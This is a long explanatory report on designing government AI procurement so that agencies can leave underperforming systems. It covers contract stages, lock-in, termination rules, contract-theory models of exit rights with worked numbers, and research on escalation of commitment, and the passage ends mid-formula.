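# Designing government AI procurement that can exit systems that underperform

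## How governments buy AI systems and why leaving them is hard

In government AI procurement, public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems and services from outside suppliers, from chatbots for office staff to software that matches travellers' faces at airports or searches aerial photographs for disaster damage. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies for the report. At the state level, *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts and found a median value of about $1 million and an average length of seven years.

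An agency usually signs a contract for an AI system before anyone knows how well the system will work on that agency's own cases. If the results disappoint, the agency may find that its staff, records and other software have come to depend on the system, so that leaving would cost more than keeping it. How hard it is to leave depends on choices that officials make, many of them before the system is in use.

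### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that reads the medical evidence in disability claims and picks out the claims an officer can approve quickly. The steps below go by their US federal names, but other governments follow them in much the same order.

The agency first writes down what the software must do, on which claims, and how often it must be right, and looks at what suppliers sell. Agencies sometimes skip this step. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, acquired one chatbot without having set a requirement for it, because a supplier had added it to building-maintenance software. Maven, a military program that searches imagery for potential targets, started without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the capability fast. Maven officials told GAO that they then could not hold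 suppliers to account for weekly deliverables.

The agency then issues a solicitation, the document that invites suppliers to bid. It sets out the requirement, the proposed contract terms and how the agency will choose a supplier. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten federal purchasing rulebook, evaluators of commercial products usually need no criteria more detailed than technical merit, price and past performance.

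Many agencies order from a contract that someone else has already negotiated instead of running a new competition. More than four in five of the state contracts that Kim and Kesari examined came through NASPO ValuePoint, a platform on which one lead state negotiates terms that other states can adopt. This saves months, but the terms are largely fixed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy software that helps draft local hazard plans, and its officials told GAO that this meant they could not require the supplier to test the system after award.

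At the award stage, the agency picks a supplier and signs a contract. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that getting this far can take two years. Signing shifts bargaining power to the supplier because the rival bidders are gone. If the agency forgot to ask for something, it must now get it from that supplier.

Engineers then connect the software to the claims database and staff log-ins, a responsible official authorises it to operate, and claims officers learn to work with its output. Much of the cost of this integration is staff time, which the contract price excludes. A flat-fee deal can make the licence almost free without reducing that cost.

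The contract then runs for a first term, often a year, in which the agency sees how the software performs on live claims. The agency can then extend the contract for further terms, called option periods, but doesn't have to. Declining an option is the cheapest legal way out, because the contract ends and the government owes no settlement for early termination. Using an option is a new decision to buy, and OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office's memorandum on AI purchases, covers it along with new contracts.

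Closeout is the final stage of the purchase. The agency and the supplier settle the last invoices, the supplier hands over or deletes the agency's data, and the agency takes the system out of service, which is called decommissioning. Decommissioning includes moving the data and either installing a replacement or going back to the old way of working.

### What counts as underperformance

A system underperforms when its results fall below the level the contract requires, or below those of the process it replaced. It can fail one of these tests and pass the other. Suppose the contract requires the claims software to be right on 95% of the claims it marks for quick approval, and that officers working alone used to be right on 93%. Software that is right on 94% breaches the contract but still does better than the officers did. An agency can compare the software with the old process only if someone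 measured the officers' accuracy before the software arrived.

A low score on a single test may not show whether a system is immature but improving or will never be reliable enough. Suppose the required score is 95% and two products both score 88% after six months. The first scored 78% at the start and 83% at three months, while the second has scored 87% or 88% throughout. There is a decent case for giving the first more time, but the second will probably not reach 95% unless the supplier changes something fundamental. Even the first product's rising scores don't prove that it will reach 95%, because its progress could stop at 91%. The supplier can nearly always promise that the next version will fix the problem, and sometimes it does.

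An agency can also have good reason to leave a system that does not underperform in this sense. VA tried software called SoKat, which scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, and retired it in January 2023 before putting it into production. Officials had decided it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

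Ordinary software mostly fails in ways that an engineer can reproduce. A tax calculator that gets one return wrong will get the same return wrong tomorrow, and a repair fixes the error permanently. An AI system, by contrast, has an accuracy rate that a test can only estimate. If the claims software gets 450 of 500 test claims right, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 93%. If the contract requires 92%, the agency and the supplier could each interpret the result in their own favor.

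Performance also depends on local data. FEMA officials found that a model for spotting damaged buildings in aerial images did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected accuracy problems in regions unlike those in its training images. A good result in one state was therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in another. FEMA still kept the supplier for another 12 months, and had retired the system by February 2026. GAO gives no reason for the retirement, but it criticized the officials for never documenting what they had learned about the model's accuracy, which meant that colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not hear about it.

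The product may also change during the contract. When a supplier swaps in a new model, accuracy can rise on most claims but fall on some, and the agency's earlier test results are for a version no longer in use. GSA officials who run USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, said they test models repeatedly, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Reliability can also decline without any change to the software, which engineers call model drift. This can happen when incoming claims become less like the ones the model learned from.

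An AI system can also become the wrong choice because a better one comes out, even if it does exactly what its supplier promised. A senior GSA official compared AI today to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista, an early search engine that lost out to Google. If an award takes two years and the contract then lasts seven, a better product will quite possibly come out before the contract ends.

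### What ties an agency to its supplier

Economists say a buyer is locked in when it stays with a supplier because switching would cost more than the better alternative is worth. For a public agency, these switching costs build up from four sources.

Data and formats are one reason leaving an AI system is hard. For example, two years of corrections by claims officers may be stored in the first supplier's own format, and a new supplier would want them to train or test its model. Legal rights matter as much as file formats. FEMA did not obtain certain data rights when it bought its damage model, and its officials could not share the model's outputs with state and federal partners. An agency without such rights may also have trouble giving the outputs to a replacement supplier.

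Integration and workflow lock the agency in more gradually. By the third year, the claims software may feed the payment system, the appeals team's work queue and the monthly statistics. To replace it, engineers have to rebuild and retest each of those connections while new claims keep arriving.

Going back to manual work is hard for an agency that no longer knows which rules to apply by hand. Staff skills and old processes fade as officers who once read every file retire, their successors learn to check the software's output, and nobody updates the old manual. Kim and Kesari describe staff who learn the vendor's system but no longer learn the process underneath it. They cite Arkansas, which could not explain the details of a model that determined benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

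The remaining source of difficulty in leaving is the contract itself. The rights it gives the agency matter more than its length, since a seven-year contract may consist largely of option periods that the agency can decline. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies buy commercial software on the licences that suppliers customarily offer the public, and generally may not demand technical information that suppliers don't customarily provide. For commercial services, the same rules leave testing before delivery to the supplier. An agency that negotiates nothing beyond these defaults may have no evidence of its own that the system is failing. If it bought a service, as in most of the contracts in GAO's sample, the supplier provides the outputs on a continuing basis, so the agency may also have nothing to run once it stops paying.

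Price terms can also make a system hard to leave. The Army rejected proposals for targeting software priced at about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for licences alone. Refusing would have been much harder if the software had already been installed across the fleet.

### When leaving is worth it

The rule for leaving compares two futures. An agency should leave when the value of the best alternative, minus the switching cost, exceeds the future value of staying:

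*A* − *C* > *S*

Here *A* is the value of the best alternative from today onward, minus what the agency would pay for it. The alternative may be a rival product, an in-house tool or a return to manual work. *C* is the switching cost, which includes everything the agency would spend or lose in the move, such as staff time and interrupted service. *S* is the value of the present system from today onward, minus its remaining fees.

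Money already spent does not affect the comparison. Suppose the benefits agency has put $8 million into its claims software. That money is gone whether the agency leaves or stays, so including it would give *A* − *C* − 8 > *S* − 8, and the eights cancel. The same would be true of $80 million. If some of what the money bought is still useful, such as a cleaned-up set of claim records, its future value belongs in *A* or *S*, regardless of what it originally cost.

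For example, if staying is worth $3 million, the alternative is worth $5 million, and switching costs $1.5 million, then leaving yields $3.5 million and the agency should leave. If switching costs $2.5 million instead, leaving yields only $2.5 million, and the agency should stay even though it knows the alternative is worth $2 million more. This is lock-in. The officials who stay are not making a mistake, though the agency may have made one years earlier when it let the switching cost, *C*, grow.

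*S* is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on whether the system will mature. Suppose the system will be worth $6 million if it reaches the required level and nothing if it never does. At even odds, *S* is the $3 million used above. If another round of tests cuts the odds of success to 30%, *S* falls to $1.8 million, and leaving becomes the better choice even at the higher switching cost. An agency can therefore improve its position by learning the odds sooner and by keeping the switching cost down. This calculation omits the value of waiting for one more test before deciding.

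### Ending a contract early

An agency that wants to leave a contract mid-term has to terminate it. US federal contracts allow this in two ways, which differ greatly in who pays.

In a termination for convenience, the government ends the contract without alleging any fault. On fixed-price contracts for commercial products and services, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026) entitles the supplier to the share of the price that matches the share of work done, plus any charges it can show resulted directly from the termination. If the claims contract is worth $6 million and the supplier has done 40% of the work, it gets $2.4 million plus charges such as the cost of cancelling computer capacity it had reserved. Only these extra charges and the staff time spent on the settlement count towards *C*, because the agency owed the $2.4 million anyway.

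Other contracts fall under Part 49 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*. On fixed-price work, the government pays for the supplier's completed work and preparations, plus a reasonable profit on both, but not for the profit the supplier had hoped to earn on work it never did. Settlements can take a long time because suppliers have a year to submit their claim. A proposed rule, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would cut that to 90 days. No date for the final rules was public in late September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), although nearly all federal agencies had adopted the interim rewrite by then.

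A termination for cause, known as termination for default in Part 49, is based on the supplier's failure to perform. The contracting officer, who has authority over the contract, must first send a cure notice, which under Part 49 gives the supplier at least ten days to fix the problem. If the supplier fails to do so, the government can end the contract, buy a replacement and charge the supplier for the extra cost. No cure notice is required when the failure is a late delivery. The supplier can appeal. If it was not in default, or had a valid excuse, the termination becomes one for convenience under Part 49 and the government pays on that basis.

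Terminating for cause is the harder route for AI purchases. The officer must point to an obligation that the supplier broke, and a contract with no accuracy threshold may not contain one. Where a threshold exists, the supplier can argue that a score a point or two below it reflects sampling error. Before ending a contract for default under Part 49, the officer must also consider how urgently the agency needs the service, whether anyone else can supply it, and how long a replacement would take. The more locked in an agency is, the weaker the case for terminating will look, even when the supplier has plainly failed.

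## Contract theory: what a right to leave is worth and what it costs

No real contract covers every way an agency's software could turn out, which leaves the agency and its supplier room for disputes. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and since the 1970s they have modelled what buyers and sellers do in situations their contract doesn't cover. These models help to estimate how much a right to leave is worth to an agency, and how much of that value the supplier will recover by charging more.

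### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, gave three reasons why long-term contracts have gaps. The parties cannot foresee every event that will call for a change. Even when they foresee one, they often can't tell what the right response is until it happens. And when the contract specifies a response to an event, they may disagree about whether the event has occurred. An accuracy threshold for AI software invites this kind of dispute. Williamson saw advantages in using an arbitrator, who can interrupt a witness to ask for an explanation of the technology. An agency could apply the idea by naming an independent evaluator in the contract and agreeing in advance that the evaluator's result will settle whether the software met the threshold.

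Gaps in a contract become expensive once one side has made an investment that is worth much less with any other partner. Once the agency has built its work around the winner's claims software, the losing bidders are no longer close substitutes. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, call this change from many bidders to mutual dependence the "Fundamental Transformation". They point out that dependence can also grow without a deliberate investment, because of what the two staffs learn by working together.

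Once a contract is running, one party can use the other's dependence to extract better terms, which is called hold-up. Suppose Congress changes the disability rules in year three and the contract does not mention rule changes. Only the supplier can update the software, so it can charge the agency almost as much as leaving would cost. Buyers can also hold up suppliers. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. If General Motors had then stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers quickly or cheaply.

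Williamson (2009), in his Nobel prize lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, predicted from this that simple contracts usually serve buyers well for generic products, but that the advantage shifts towards in-house work as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other. By this reasoning, an agency can safely buy an office chatbot that a dozen firms offer, but should more seriously consider building its own claims software if that software will feed its payment system. It can also buy a less specialised version. Tadelis and Williamson treat the degree of dependence as partly a design choice, in which a buyer can give up some performance to depend less on the supplier.

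Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found severe limits on filling the gaps in a contract with a clause that adjusts the terms automatically as events unfold, because the parties can always cancel the original contract and negotiate a new one. A clause that ends the contract if the software fails a test has the same weakness. If the agency's officials and the supplier both prefer to carry on after a failure, they can agree to waive the clause. Someone outside the deal, such as a budget office, would have to hold them to it.

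### What the right to leave is worth

Suppose the claims software costs the agency $10 million to set up and $4 million a year in fees for five years. There is a 40% chance that it works and yields $12 million a year in benefits. Otherwise it yields $2 million a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, a dollar in year five counts the same as a dollar today.

A binding five-year contract costs $30 million in total. The system has a 40% chance of working, and its benefits are $60 million if it works and $10 million if it doesn't. The expected benefit is 0.4 × $60 million + 0.6 × $10 million = $30 million, so the purchase has an expected net value of zero.

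Now suppose that a test at the end of year one shows whether the system has failed, and that leaving costs $2 million. If it has failed, staying for four more years would cost $16 million in fees and bring in $8 million, a loss of $8 million. Leaving would limit that loss to $2 million.

| Net value, $ million | Binding contract | Right to leave after year one |
|---|---|---|
| System works (40% chance) | +30 | +30 |
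| System fails (60% chance) | −20 | −14 |
| Expected value | 0 | +3.6 |

The right to leave is therefore worth $3.6 million to the agency, which is the $6 million it saves by leaving a failed system multiplied by the 60% chance of failure. The right also makes some riskier purchases worthwhile, because the agency breaks even if the system has about a 32% chance of working, compared with 40% under the binding contract.

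Economists call such a right a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to trade at a set price. The standard account is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An option is worth more when the possible outcomes differ more, because its owner keeps the good result and avoids part of the bad one. If a working system yielded $13.5 million a year and a failed one $1 million, the average benefit would be the same as before, but the right to leave would be worth $6 million. Exit rights are therefore worth most for unproven technology and very little for software that already runs well in twenty similar agencies.

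### What can use up the gain

The right to leave becomes worthless once leaving costs $8 million, even if the contract still grants it, because the agency then loses as much by leaving a failed system as by keeping it. If the agency lets the cost of leaving rise from $2 million to $5 million during the first year, for example by retiring its old process, the right loses half its value.

A higher fee can also cancel the gain from the right to leave. With that right, the agency has a 40% chance of paying for five years and a 60% chance of paying for one, which averages 2.6 years. Spread over 2.6 years, the $3.6 million gain is about $1.4 million a year. If the supplier raises its annual fee by that much, from $4 million to $5.4 million, the agency is no better off than under the binding contract.

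The contract also needs to set the price of the later years in advance. Suppose the agency signs for only one year and leaves the fee for years two to five open. It can leave a failed system for $2 million, but it is exposed to hold-up if the software succeeds. Assume that no rival product exists, that $4 million a year just covers the supplier's costs, and that the two sides split the gain from continuing equally, as is common in these models. The gain is $34 million, so the supplier takes $17 million and the annual fee rises to $8.25 million. The expected value of the purchase falls to −$3.2 million, worse than under the binding contract. Option periods at agreed prices protect the agency from being locked into a failed system and from hold-up over a successful one.

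Test errors do the most damage. If the test is wrong 20% of the time in each direction and the agency follows it mechanically, the value of the purchase falls from $3.6 million to $0.16 million. Most of the loss comes from dropping good software. The agency has an 8% chance of abandoning a working system, which costs it $34 million compared with staying, or $2.72 million on average. It has a 12% chance of keeping a failed system, but that mistake costs only $6 million, or $0.72 million on average. When an agency sets a milestone for a system with large possible benefits, it should therefore take more care to avoid false failures than false passes, which also affects how many cases the test needs.

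This example shows the value of waiting for one more test, which Section 1's rule for leaving omitted. After a failing score, there is still a one-in-seven chance that the system works. Leaving at once costs $2 million, and staying until year five regardless loses $2.29 million on average. If the agency runs the software for another year, repeats the test and leaves only after a second failure, it loses about $0.29 million on average. This policy raises the value of the whole purchase to $1.12 million. A free, immediate second test would raise it to $1.76 million.

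Both figures assume that the two tests err independently. If both use the same unrepresentative claims, the second adds little information. Dixit and Pindyck treat this kind of patience as rational when closing a project is costly and conditions may improve. But after two independent failures, the chance that the software works is 4%, and the agency should leave.

### Why suppliers may not believe the threat to leave

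An agency with the right to leave a failed system may still find that paying to repair it is the better deal. Suppliers who expect this risk less by offering a weak product. Economists call this problem a soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai used for socialist firms whose losses the state always covered.

In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) explained soft budget constraints without relying on political pressure or attachment to money already spent. In their model, a good project takes one period, a poor project takes two, and each period requires one unit of money. The lender can't tell them apart at the start. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.5 units. A lender who knew at the start that it was poor would refuse to spend two units on it. But by the time the lender finds out, the first unit is gone, and it makes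 sense to spend one more to get 1.5 back. The entrepreneur gains privately from a finished project and loses from an abandoned one. Entrepreneurs with poor projects therefore wouldn't apply if they were certain the lender would refuse the second unit, but the lender can't credibly promise to refuse.

The claims software can produce the same trap. Suppose the supplier could raise a failed system's benefits from $2 million to $5.5 million a year for another $3 million. After year one, the agency would gain $3 million by paying for the repair and staying, but lose $2 million by leaving. It should pay, even though the purchase as a whole still loses $9 million. If the odds of a good system stay at 40%, the option to repair helps the agency, raising the expected value of the purchase from $3.6 million to $6.6 million. But the prospect of a rescue may also attract weak suppliers. If enough of them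 bid to cut the odds to 20%, the expected value drops to −$1.2 million.

Public agencies are especially likely to keep funding a poor project. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a funder who counts everyone's benefits, not just its own profit, will refinance such a project even more readily. An agency does roughly this when it includes the supplier's jobs or the prestige of a finished project in its business case.

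Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money between lenders. A second lender cannot observe how carefully the first has supervised the project, so the first has to give up part of the return and has less reason to supervise well. This makes a poor project less valuable, so refinancing it may no longer be profitable and the threat to stop becomes credible. A government could try something similar by having a separate body hold the money for later years. The analogy is loose, since that body could have the same information and reasons to continue. Dewatripont and Maskin also stress that hard budgets can discourage projects that are slow but very profitable. Similarly, a strict cutoff could end an AI project whose system's accuracy is low but rising.

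### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

How the agency pays affects how easily it can change course. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum and keeps whatever it saves. Under a cost-plus contract, the agency reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) argued in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* that cost-plus contracts suit more complex projects because renegotiating a fixed price is costly.

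Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, restated the model compactly. Let *τ* be the probability that the original design covers whatever happens. Write *c*₁ and *c*₀ for the cost under cost-plus and fixed-price terms, and *v*₁ and *v*₀ for what the project is worth to the buyer under each if the design has to change. For a given design, cost-plus is better when

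(1 − *τ*)(*v*₁ − *v*₀) > *c*₁ − *c*₀

The left side is the expected saving on renegotiation, and the right side is the extra cost from weaker incentives to economise. If cost-plus adds $1 million to the cost but saves $4 million in renegotiation costs whenever the design changes, cost-plus is better when the chance of a change exceeds 25%.

For an agency that does not yet know what its AI system must do, that chance is probably high. The model supports reimbursing the supplier's costs during a short exploratory phase, then moving to a fixed price once the requirement has settled. The agency can also leave the exploratory phase cheaply, because it has already reimbursed the supplier. However, a supplier that charges by the hour has little reason to work quickly or to report that the tool will never be good enough.

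The evidence comes from construction, where private owners of non-residential buildings in Northern California negotiated 44% of their contracts between 1995 and 2000 and put only 18% out to open competitive bidding. The public sector used competitive bidding for 97% of its building contracts. Bajari and colleagues found that private owners were more likely to negotiate complicated projects, and concluded that public buyers were losing efficiency on such projects. Competitively bid contracts mostly have fixed prices, so purchasing rules that favour bidding can push an agency towards the form of contract that is hardest to adapt. But bidding also limits favouritism, which matters more for a public agency than for a private developer.

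### What suppliers do when the agency can leave

The main objection to generous exit rights is that a supplier who can lose the contract will invest less in the buyer's particular needs and charge more for what it does provide. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, offer a way to examine the first half of this. They modelled a provider, such as a prison operator, who can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by *b*(*e*), while the improvements are worth *β*(*i*). None of this is in the contract. For society as a whole, the best levels of effort satisfy

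*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1

where the primes mean the gain or loss from one more unit of effort, and the 1 is what that unit costs. A private contractor instead chooses

*c*′(*e*) = 1 and ½*β*′(*i*) = 1

The contractor ignores the quality lost when it cuts costs, and it has to bargain with the government over payment for any improvement, which leaves it with half the improvement's value. It therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. For example, an AI supplier might switch to a cheaper model that still passes the contract's test but handles unusual claims badly.

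The model also covers replacement, though only of a government employee. The employee's share of an improvement is *λ*/2, where *λ* is the fraction of the employee's ideas that the government could not use without the employee. If the government can keep half of the ideas after hiring someone else, the share falls to a quarter. Similarly, the more of an AI supplier's work an agency can hand to a successor, including corrected records and tuned settings, the less the supplier may gain by doing that work well. The data rights that make leaving possible may therefore weaken the supplier's incentive to invest. Hart and colleagues assume, citing earlier work by Williamson, Klein and others, that contractors need long contracts before they will make specialised investments.

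Exit rights can also make suppliers try harder. Hart and colleagues show that competing suppliers have the right incentives when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, because each supplier loses customers if it cuts quality. Suppose the claims supplier makes a profit of $1 million a year. Under the binding contract, it earns $5 million whether or not the software works. If the agency can leave, the supplier earns $5 million from a success and $1 million from a failure, so raising the chance of success by ten percentage points is worth $0.4 million to it. The supplier may direct that effort at passing the test instead of doing the job, but the binding contract gives it no such incentive. The objection is therefore weak for chatbots that many firms sell and much stronger for software that one firm must build around a single agency's records.

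The second half of the objection is that a right to leave raises the price. Suppose the supplier spends $3 million adapting the software and $3.4 million a year running it. With five guaranteed years, an annual fee of $4 million just covers both. If the agency can leave after year one, the supplier expects only 2.6 years of fees and must charge about $4.55 million a year to break even. The higher fee cuts the expected value of the right to leave from $3.6 million to $2.16 million. The right would be worth nothing if $7.5 million of the supplier's $20 million five-year cost were upfront investment, because running the software would then cost so little that even a failed system would be worth keeping.

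A supplier that is 90% sure its product will pass the test would need to add only about $50,000 a year to its fee. But if the agency can also leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as a budget cut, even a confident supplier has to charge for that risk. A small firm that can't absorb a loss may not bid at all.

Highway paving gives a rough idea of how much bidders charge for contract problems. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) finds that the costs of adapting incomplete paving contracts account for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. If a right to leave raised the claims software's $4 million fee by the same percentages, the agency would keep between $2.1 million and $2.8 million of its $3.6 million gain. But the paving firms were pricing renegotiation, not the loss of the contract, and their technology was mature, so the premium for unproven AI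 could easily be larger.

### Compensating the supplier

Agencies can offer suppliers some protection in return for a lower fee. The table compares the usual forms of protection for the supplier with $3 million of its own money at stake, assuming the test is accurate and suppliers break even on average.

| Arrangement | Annual fee, $ million | Cost of leaving after year one, $ million | Value to the agency, $ million |
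|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.55 | 2 | 2.16 |
| Termination fee of $2.4 million | 4.00 | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Agency pays $3 million for set-up work | 3.40 | 2 | 2.16 |
| Guaranteed two-year minimum | 4.34 | Cannot leave until the end of year two | 1.32 |

The first three rows have the same value because somebody must pay the supplier's $3 million cost. Protection shifts the risk from the supplier to the government, which can help because a government can usually bear a $3 million loss more easily than a small software firm can.

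A termination fee works best when it matches what the supplier has not yet recovered. Here that is $2.4 million after year one, falling by $0.6 million each year. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, connects such commitments with irreversible, specialised investments, so an agency has little reason to promise a termination fee for an off-the-shelf product. A $6 million fee would make the right to leave worthless, because leaving would cost $8 million in total. Even with the $2.4 million fee, a single failing score would no longer justify leaving when the test is wrong 20% of the time.

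Paying for set-up work keeps the cost of leaving low, and the agency can ask to own the results. But the supplier then gains nothing if the agency stays, because its annual fee only covers its running costs. The agency can fix this by paying $1.5 million when the supplier delivers the work and another $3.75 million if the system passes the test. The average cost is the same, since a 40% chance of paying $3.75 million averages $1.5 million. The split also discourages bids from suppliers who privately doubt their product, which partly addresses the problem of weak bidders that Dewatripont and Maskin describe.

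A guaranteed minimum term is the most expensive protection in this example because the agency has to run a failed system for an extra year. The supplier spends $3.4 million in that year to produce $2 million of benefits, so with a 60% chance of failure, the expected waste is $0.84 million. The guarantee makes more sense when one year is too short to judge the software, because the agency would want a second year of evidence anyway. A weaker promise is the requirements contract, discussed by Rasmusen, in which the buyer agrees to buy all it needs of a product from one supplier for a set period. This protects the supplier from being replaced by a rival while leaving the agency free to go back to manual work. It suits an agency whose main worry is that AI cannot yet do the job, but not one that expects a better product next year.

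## Experiments and surveys on why organisations continue failing projects

The examples in Section 2 assumed that an agency leaves a failed system whenever leaving is the better option. But people sometimes keep investing in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, a behaviour that psychologists and management researchers have studied for fifty years and call escalation of commitment. Much of their evidence comes from students spending imaginary money, and attempts to repeat the most famous experiment have had little success. Still, auditors describe similar behaviour in real software projects, and some of the remedies that worked in experiments would be easy to write into a contract.

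### Responsibility for the first decision

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of an imaginary company. Half of them chose which division would receive an initial $10 million, and the other half read that a previous executive had made that choice. Some students then saw several years of good results and others saw bad ones, before they all split another $20 million between the divisions.

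Students who had made the initial choice and seen it go badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $8 million to $9 million from the other three groups. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people put more money into a poor choice to convince themselves and others that it wasn't a mistake. If he was right, the official who picked the claims software is the wrong person to decide whether to renew it.

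Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Armstrong and colleagues (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons on advertising and product-design decisions with 365 people and found little sign of it. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat Staw's experiment, also with 365 people, but their participants invested more in the more promising projects. Another replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) had mixed results. Davis and Bobko (1986) set the problem in the public sector and found that the outcome depended on how they framed the feedback.

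A large older literature points the other way. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled it in a meta-analysis, which *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) cites among numerous studies in which people responsible for a project were more likely to continue it. Pooled averages can exaggerate an effect, though, if journals were more willing to publish positive results. Personal responsibility probably makes some people persist, but an agency shouldn't assume it is the main cause.

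An official can also continue a failing project out of self-interest. In a laboratory experiment by Harrison and Harrell (1993), people were more likely to continue a doubtful project if they believed that only they knew its prospects and that stopping it would damage their careers. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) suggests that this explanation fits software especially well because outsiders find it hard to see how a project is going. A manager who reports bad news may lose their job even if the cause was bad luck, since superiors can't tell it from poor work.

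### Money already spent

Section 1 showed that money already spent cancels out of the decision to leave. Economists call this money a sunk cost because no later decision can recover it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people ignore sunk costs. They asked 61 students to imagine buying a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be sold or returned. Thirty-three of the students chose the more expensive trip, which they expected to enjoy less.

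Arkes and Blumer also tested the sunk-cost effect with real money, by giving discounts to a random selection of the first 60 people who bought season tickets for a university theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets each on average, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount of $2 or $7. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The evidence is weak because each group had fewer than 20 people and the early difference would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. If the effect is real, it seems to fade within a year.

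Their most relevant scenario for procurement is about an aircraft that radar can't detect. Participants played the president of a company that had put $10 million into developing one. With the project 90% complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper version. When asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the budget, 41 of 48 participants said yes. A separate group read that the company had spent nothing so far and could use its last $1 million to develop the same inferior aircraft, and only 10 of 60 wanted to do so.

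Past spending also raised people's estimates of a project's chance of success. In a repeat of the scenario, participants who had already invested gave the aircraft a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. In Section 1's rule for leaving, the value of staying, *S*, depends on the odds that the system will mature. For software worth $6 million if it works and nothing otherwise, seven extra percentage points would add $0.42 million to *S*. An agency that asks its project team for the odds may therefore get a biased answer, even if the team is sincere.

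Training doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were just as prone to the sunk cost error. They explained the error partly through prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In that theory, someone who has already lost a lot is less bothered by a further loss, and a sure loss looks especially bad. Cancelling a project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of avoiding it.

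In *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects* (1994), Keil, Mixon and colleagues ran similar experiments about IT projects in more than one culture. They concluded that high past spending may lead people to commit more to an IT project.

### Nearness to completion

In the aircraft scenario, the company that had spent 90% of its budget was also 90% finished, so participants may have wanted to finish the job more than to avoid wasting money. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion independently. Their results suggested that completion had the stronger influence, and that earlier researchers had sometimes mistaken it for the effect of sunk costs. Keil, Truex and Mixon (1995) suggested the opposite, and Keil and colleagues considered the question unresolved in 2000.

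Being close to completion can be a good reason to continue a project. If $1 million more will finish a system worth $3 million, the agency should spend it, however much it has spent already. The danger is misjudging how close the project is. Programmers' estimates of progress often climb steadily to about 90% and then stall, and some projects stay at a reported 90% for half of their duration.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI accuracy scores, which don't measure how much of the work is done. A system that scores 90% against a requirement of 95% looks almost finished, but it may stop improving before it reaches 95%.

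### When persistence is rational

*Managing information technology project escalation and de-escalation* (Pan, Pan and Newman, 2009) describes a view, going back to Bowen (1987), that escalation, or continuing a troubled project, is a dilemma and not necessarily an error. On this view, decision-makers have to choose while the feedback is ambiguous and the future is uncertain, so a project that later fails may have been a reasonable bet at the time.

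In Section 2, the agency did better to keep the claims software for a second test than to drop it after one failing score. An auditor who looked only at that score might call that decision escalation. Continuing can also make sense when the purchase itself was a mistake, as in the soft budget constraint.

Researchers can separate bias from good judgement by changing something that has no bearing on a project's future and seeing whether the decision changes. Arkes and Blumer varied past spending, and Staw varied who had made the first choice. If the groups then decide differently, the difference is hard to justify as reasonable patience with the project.

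Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, went further by measuring what managers believed before and after bad news. The managers in their experiment considered launching a new product and later had to decide whether to drop it. The researchers varied how involved each manager was in the launch decision, how favourable the initial information was, and how badly the product then did. They described the updating of beliefs roughly like this:

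*F*₂ = *aN* + *bF*₁ + *cV*

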